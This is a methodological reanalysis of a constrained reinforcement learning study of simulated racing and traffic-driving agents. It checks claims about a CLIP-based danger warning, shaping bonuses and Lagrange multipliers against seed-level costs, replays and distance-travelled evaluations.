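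| Runs | Final cost, by seed | Average | Seeds over the limit | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated bonus, with warning | 23.2, 44.2, 24.1 | 30.5 | 1 of 3 | 0.66 |
| Full bonus, with warning | 53.9, 23.4, 43.2 | 40.2 | 2 of 3 | 1.26 |
| Full bonus, no warning | 46.8, 32.4, 42.8 | 40.7 | 3 of 3 | Not reported |

### The tempting verdict

Costs near or above the limit and positive multipliers suggest that the constraint is binding. The warning appears to bring one more seed under the limit, and the gate appears to lower cost further with about half the penalty. The logged return is around 64 with the full bonus, so the car seems to be driving well.

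Tetteh and Fleming drew much the same conclusion in June. They wrote that the multiplier rose "noticeably faster" with the warning and credited the warning with the one-seed difference.

The costs by seed cast doubt on this. The gate lowered cost on two seeds but raised it from 23.4 to 44.2 on the third. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and six of them favour the gate at least as strongly as the real grouping does, so the one-sided p-value is 0.30. For the warning it is 0.50. With only three runs in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, which would require the two groups to separate perfectly.

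The two gated seeds under the limit also have margins of only 1.9 and 0.9. The logged cost is an average over 100 episodes. In the team's later evaluation of the gated policies, 10.7% of episodes had a cost above 100. If training costs were similarly uneven, the average has a standard error of at least about 2, so neither margin is distinguishable from zero.

The number of seeds over the limit is uncertain because the June and September papers list different final costs for the runs with the full bonus and the warning, and only the raw logs can show which list is right. The June paper lists 36.3, 54.4 and 29.8, while the September paper lists 53.9, 23.4 and 43.2. Both sets average 40.2, but all three June figures are over the limit, which would eliminate the warning's one-seed advantage.

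The multiplier had probably not settled either. With Adam and a step size of 0.035, 50 updates under a steady violation raise it by only about 1.75. The runs with the full bonus ended with a multiplier of 1.26 and cost still 15 above the limit, so training may have stopped before the penalty finished growing.

### Replaying the multiplier without the warning

A log that contains the cost and the danger score for every epoch is enough to measure the warning's direct effect on the multiplier, with no further training:

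1. Start from the logged initial multiplier, with Adam's running averages at zero.
2. For each epoch, calculate $g$ from the logged cost and danger score, apply the Adam update, and raise any negative multiplier to zero.
3. Compare the result with the logged multiplier. A mismatch means that the replay has the wrong settings or pairs each cost with the wrong update.
4. Repeat the calculation with the danger score removed from $g$.

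Tetteh and Fleming did this for 8,572 epochs from 189 runs, including runs on other tasks. Their replay matched the logged multipliers to within 0.0000007. Removing the warning changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036 in any run, or about 0.03% of a multiplier of 1.26.

The reason is that the warning was much smaller than the gap between cost and the limit. The danger score averaged 0.624 in the racing runs, so the warning added $0.01 \times 0.124 = 0.00124$ to $g$. The median gap was 15.2, about 12,000 times as much. The warning decided the sign of $g$ only in the four epochs when cost exactly equalled the limit.

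A replay keeps the logged costs fixed, so it leaves out how a different multiplier would have changed the policy. With a change this small, that effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. On an easier version of the track, the team repeated five runs with identical settings, and in four of the five pairs the costs differed more than twofold in at least one epoch. The difference between final costs of 40.2 and 40.7 is therefore no evidence for the warning. In another comparison, which tripled the weight on the warning, the final cost was 41.4 for the runs with the warning and 27.5 for those without it.

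The faster rise that the June paper described was also tiny. The average multipliers with and without the warning differed by at most 0.029 over the first 39 epochs, less than one Adam step, and the direction of the difference varied between seeds.

A heavier weight would not have turned the score into a useful warning. Like the mean bias of a scorer, the added term only shifts the level at which cost settles:

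$$J_C = 25 - 0.01\,(0.624 - 0.5) = 24.9988.$$

Tightening the limit by one whole unit would require a weight of about 8, and setting the limit to 24 would have the same effect without CLIP. The danger score barely varied in the team's test episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.0065. Averaging it over an epoch also discards the timing of any danger, so this update would lose the advance warning from even a perfect crash detector.

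CLIP did not detect crashes in advance. The team looked at steps without contact and tested whether any of four CLIP-based signals was higher when contact followed within 1 to 40 steps. An AUROC above 0.5 would mean the signal tended to be higher before contact, but all 96 pooled values were between 0.149 and 0.497. The step number alone, which contains no image information, reached 0.512 to 0.614.

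The warning can't explain the multipliers of 0.66 and 1.26 either, because the average danger score was 0.624 in both groups. The gated runs had a lower multiplier because their policies had produced lower costs during training.

### Removing the bonus from the return

The logged return includes the shaping bonus, so an average safe-driving score of 0.635 adds 63.5 to each episode's return wherever the car goes. Subtracting the bonus leaves the return from the task.

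| Runs | Logged return | Bonus | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, linked CLIP scores | 21.62 | 21.28 | 0.34 |
| CPO, separate CLIP scores | 63.88 | 63.63 | 0.24 |
| Full bonus, with warning | 63.83 | 63.50 | 0.33 |
| Full bonus, no warning | 63.77 | 63.54 | 0.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

The CPO runs use a different constrained algorithm and come in two versions. One normalises CLIP's scores for safe and dangerous descriptions together, which lowers the safe-driving score, and the other keeps them separate. The June paper treated the gap between 21.6 and 63.9 as a large gain from separate scores. Without the bonus, the joint version is ahead by 0.1, and which version is ahead depends on how many epochs the average covers.

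The June comparison with PPO-Lagrangian also reverses on task return alone. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than any CLIP run in the table, although Tetteh and Fleming described its return as having collapsed and the CLIP runs as keeping a substantial return. All these task returns are tiny compared with the bonus of 10 for reaching one goal.

A similar mix-up affected the June paper's test of whether the warning merely acts like a larger step size. Doubling the multiplier's step size gave a return of 0.2 without the warning and 63.9 with it. The paper took this as evidence that the warning rescued training. But the run with a return of 0.2 had no shaping bonus, which the paper partly acknowledges in a footnote to the table.

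The bonus also explains why return stayed flat when the team compared limits of 15, 25 and 35. The June paper's version of that comparison averaged the costs over different windows. At the final epoch they were 33.8, 40.7 and 49.6, so cost did rise with the limit. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that the penalty was influencing the policy.

The subtraction doesn't work for the gated runs because their logs omit the gate's value. The alternative is to run the saved policies without the bonus, which the team did for five additional gated runs whose gate settings came from 500 images collected before training. These calibrated runs had a logged return of 31.8 but a return of only 0.06 in evaluation.

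### Checking whether the car went anywhere

Tetteh and Fleming then measured progress in 1,000 evaluation episodes from 20 runs. No car reached a goal. The table gives averages for the 19 runs with a trained policy.

| Runs | Distance travelled | Progress towards the goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 |
| CPO without CLIP | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 |
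| Calibrated gated bonus, with warning | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 |
| Full bonus, with warning | 2.14 | 0.55 | 22.6 |
| Full bonus, no warning | 1.91 | 0.57 | 21.6 |

The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne* lists seven starting points, with each goal at the next point. The closest neighbouring points are about 9.3 units apart in a straight line, so most of the constrained cars covered less than a quarter of the shortest stage.

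Across these six averages, cost has a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled and 0.991 with progress. Low cost on this track therefore largely means the car hardly moved, although the high correlations come mainly from PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which travelled furthest. The other four groups covered between 1.91 and 2.31 units, yet their costs differ by a factor of 2.5. Across the 950 episodes, the correlation between cost and distance is only 0.382.

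The calibrated gated runs had a lower cost than the runs with the full bonus and the warning, but the gap of 6.9 is only about one standard error, so noise can explain it. Inactivity can't be the reason, since the gated cars travelled slightly further. Changing the evaluation scenarios made a larger difference. The runs with the full bonus and the warning had an average cost of 39.6 on one set of 50 episodes per run and 22.6 on another.

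The excluded run shows how evaluating saved policies can mislead. It had trained for 39 epochs but saved only its initial, untrained policy, which had an average cost of 307.9. Including it would have raised the average cost for the runs without the warning from 21.6 to 117.1 and made the warning look like a major improvement.

### Two baselines with opposite answers

To judge the whole method, the team compared the calibrated gated runs with two baselines, both PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP. The matched baseline used the same starting multiplier as the gated runs and made the same number of passes over each batch of data. The unmatched baseline started its multiplier at zero and made a quarter as many passes. A catastrophe is an episode with a cost above 100, four times the limit.

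| | Calibrated gated runs | Matched baseline | Unmatched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Passes over each batch | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Catastrophes in the first 20 episodes per run | 8 of 100 | 1 of 40 | 11 of 60 |
| Average cost over 50 episodes per run | 22.1 | 10.7 | 108.6 |

The new method's catastrophe rate is 10.3 percentage points lower than the unmatched baseline's but 5.5 points higher than the matched baseline's.

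The matched comparison is fairer, but it has only two seeds, neither of which the three unmatched baseline runs used. One catastrophe in 40 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, even before allowing for differences between seeds. The ranking also depends on the averaging window. At the final epoch, the matched baseline had a cost of 20.9 and the gated runs 22.4, but over the last ten epochs they averaged 41.4 and 22.5.

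The gap between the baselines more likely comes from the number of passes or the choice of seeds than from the starting multipliers, which differ by 0.001, much less than one Adam step. The published runs aren't enough to separate those two causes.

### The verdict and the missing runs

The warning signal did not strengthen the multiplier. The replay establishes this directly, and no extra run is necessary.

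The limit of 25 is reachable, because both matched baseline runs and three of the five calibrated gated runs averaged less than 25 in evaluation. A minimum-cost run is therefore unnecessary to establish this. These averages don't show that a car can meet the limit while completing the route.

The constraint appears to be binding on the policies that this training finds. PPO and the unmatched baseline used the same seeds and number of passes. In the progress evaluation, PPO had a task return of 1.45 and a cost of 342, while the baseline had a return of 0.63 and a cost of 86. It is unclear whether the constraint is binding for the task as a whole. A competent driver would earn 10 at each goal and might hardly touch a barrier, in which case the limit would be slack.

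The cost correctly counts contact, so the inactive policies are not evidence that the cost is wrong. The average could still be the wrong statistic for a rule about single episodes. The calibrated gated runs averaged 22.1, within the limit, but 6.4% of their episodes were catastrophes.

Four sets of runs would settle most of the remaining questions:

- **Policies that complete the route.** This comes first, because a safety comparison between cars that barely move has little value. On an empty version of the track, where hitting a wall costs nothing, PPO's return was still only 1.6. The car's difficulty in learning to drive therefore does not come from the constraint alone.
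- **An unconstrained run with the same shaping bonus.** The closest published run used a different CLIP bonus and had a cost of about 180.
- **More seeds for the matched baseline.** These should include the seeds of the gated runs, with distance and progress recorded.
- **More seeds with and without the gate.** At the observed spread, detecting a cost difference of 9.7 at two standard errors would take about 16 seeds per group. That means 26 more runs at roughly 23 GPU-hours each.

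### A stronger result on MetaDrive Hard

The evidence for the same method is stronger on MetaDrive Hard, a driving simulation with dense traffic. The catastrophe rate was 31.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4% with the gated bonus, with ten seeds and 500 episodes for each. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, and nine of the ten seeds improved. Average task return rose from −653 to −468. The replay rules out the warning as the cause, so the gated bonus is the main remaining difference between the methods.

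Some of the improvement may still come from inactive cars. With the gated bonus, 28.6% of episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, and these episodes came mostly from two seeds. Leaving them out of both groups gives catastrophe rates of about 27% with the gated bonus and 33% for PPO-Lagrangian, which halves the gap. This adjustment is rough because it selects episodes partly by their cost. Recording the distance driven in each episode would better separate careful driving from standing still.

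Tetteh and Fleming trained five more policies with the same gated settings, and these had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%. On the easiest MetaDrive setting, the gated bonus raised the rate from 14.0% to 32.7%, and the team could not identify why.
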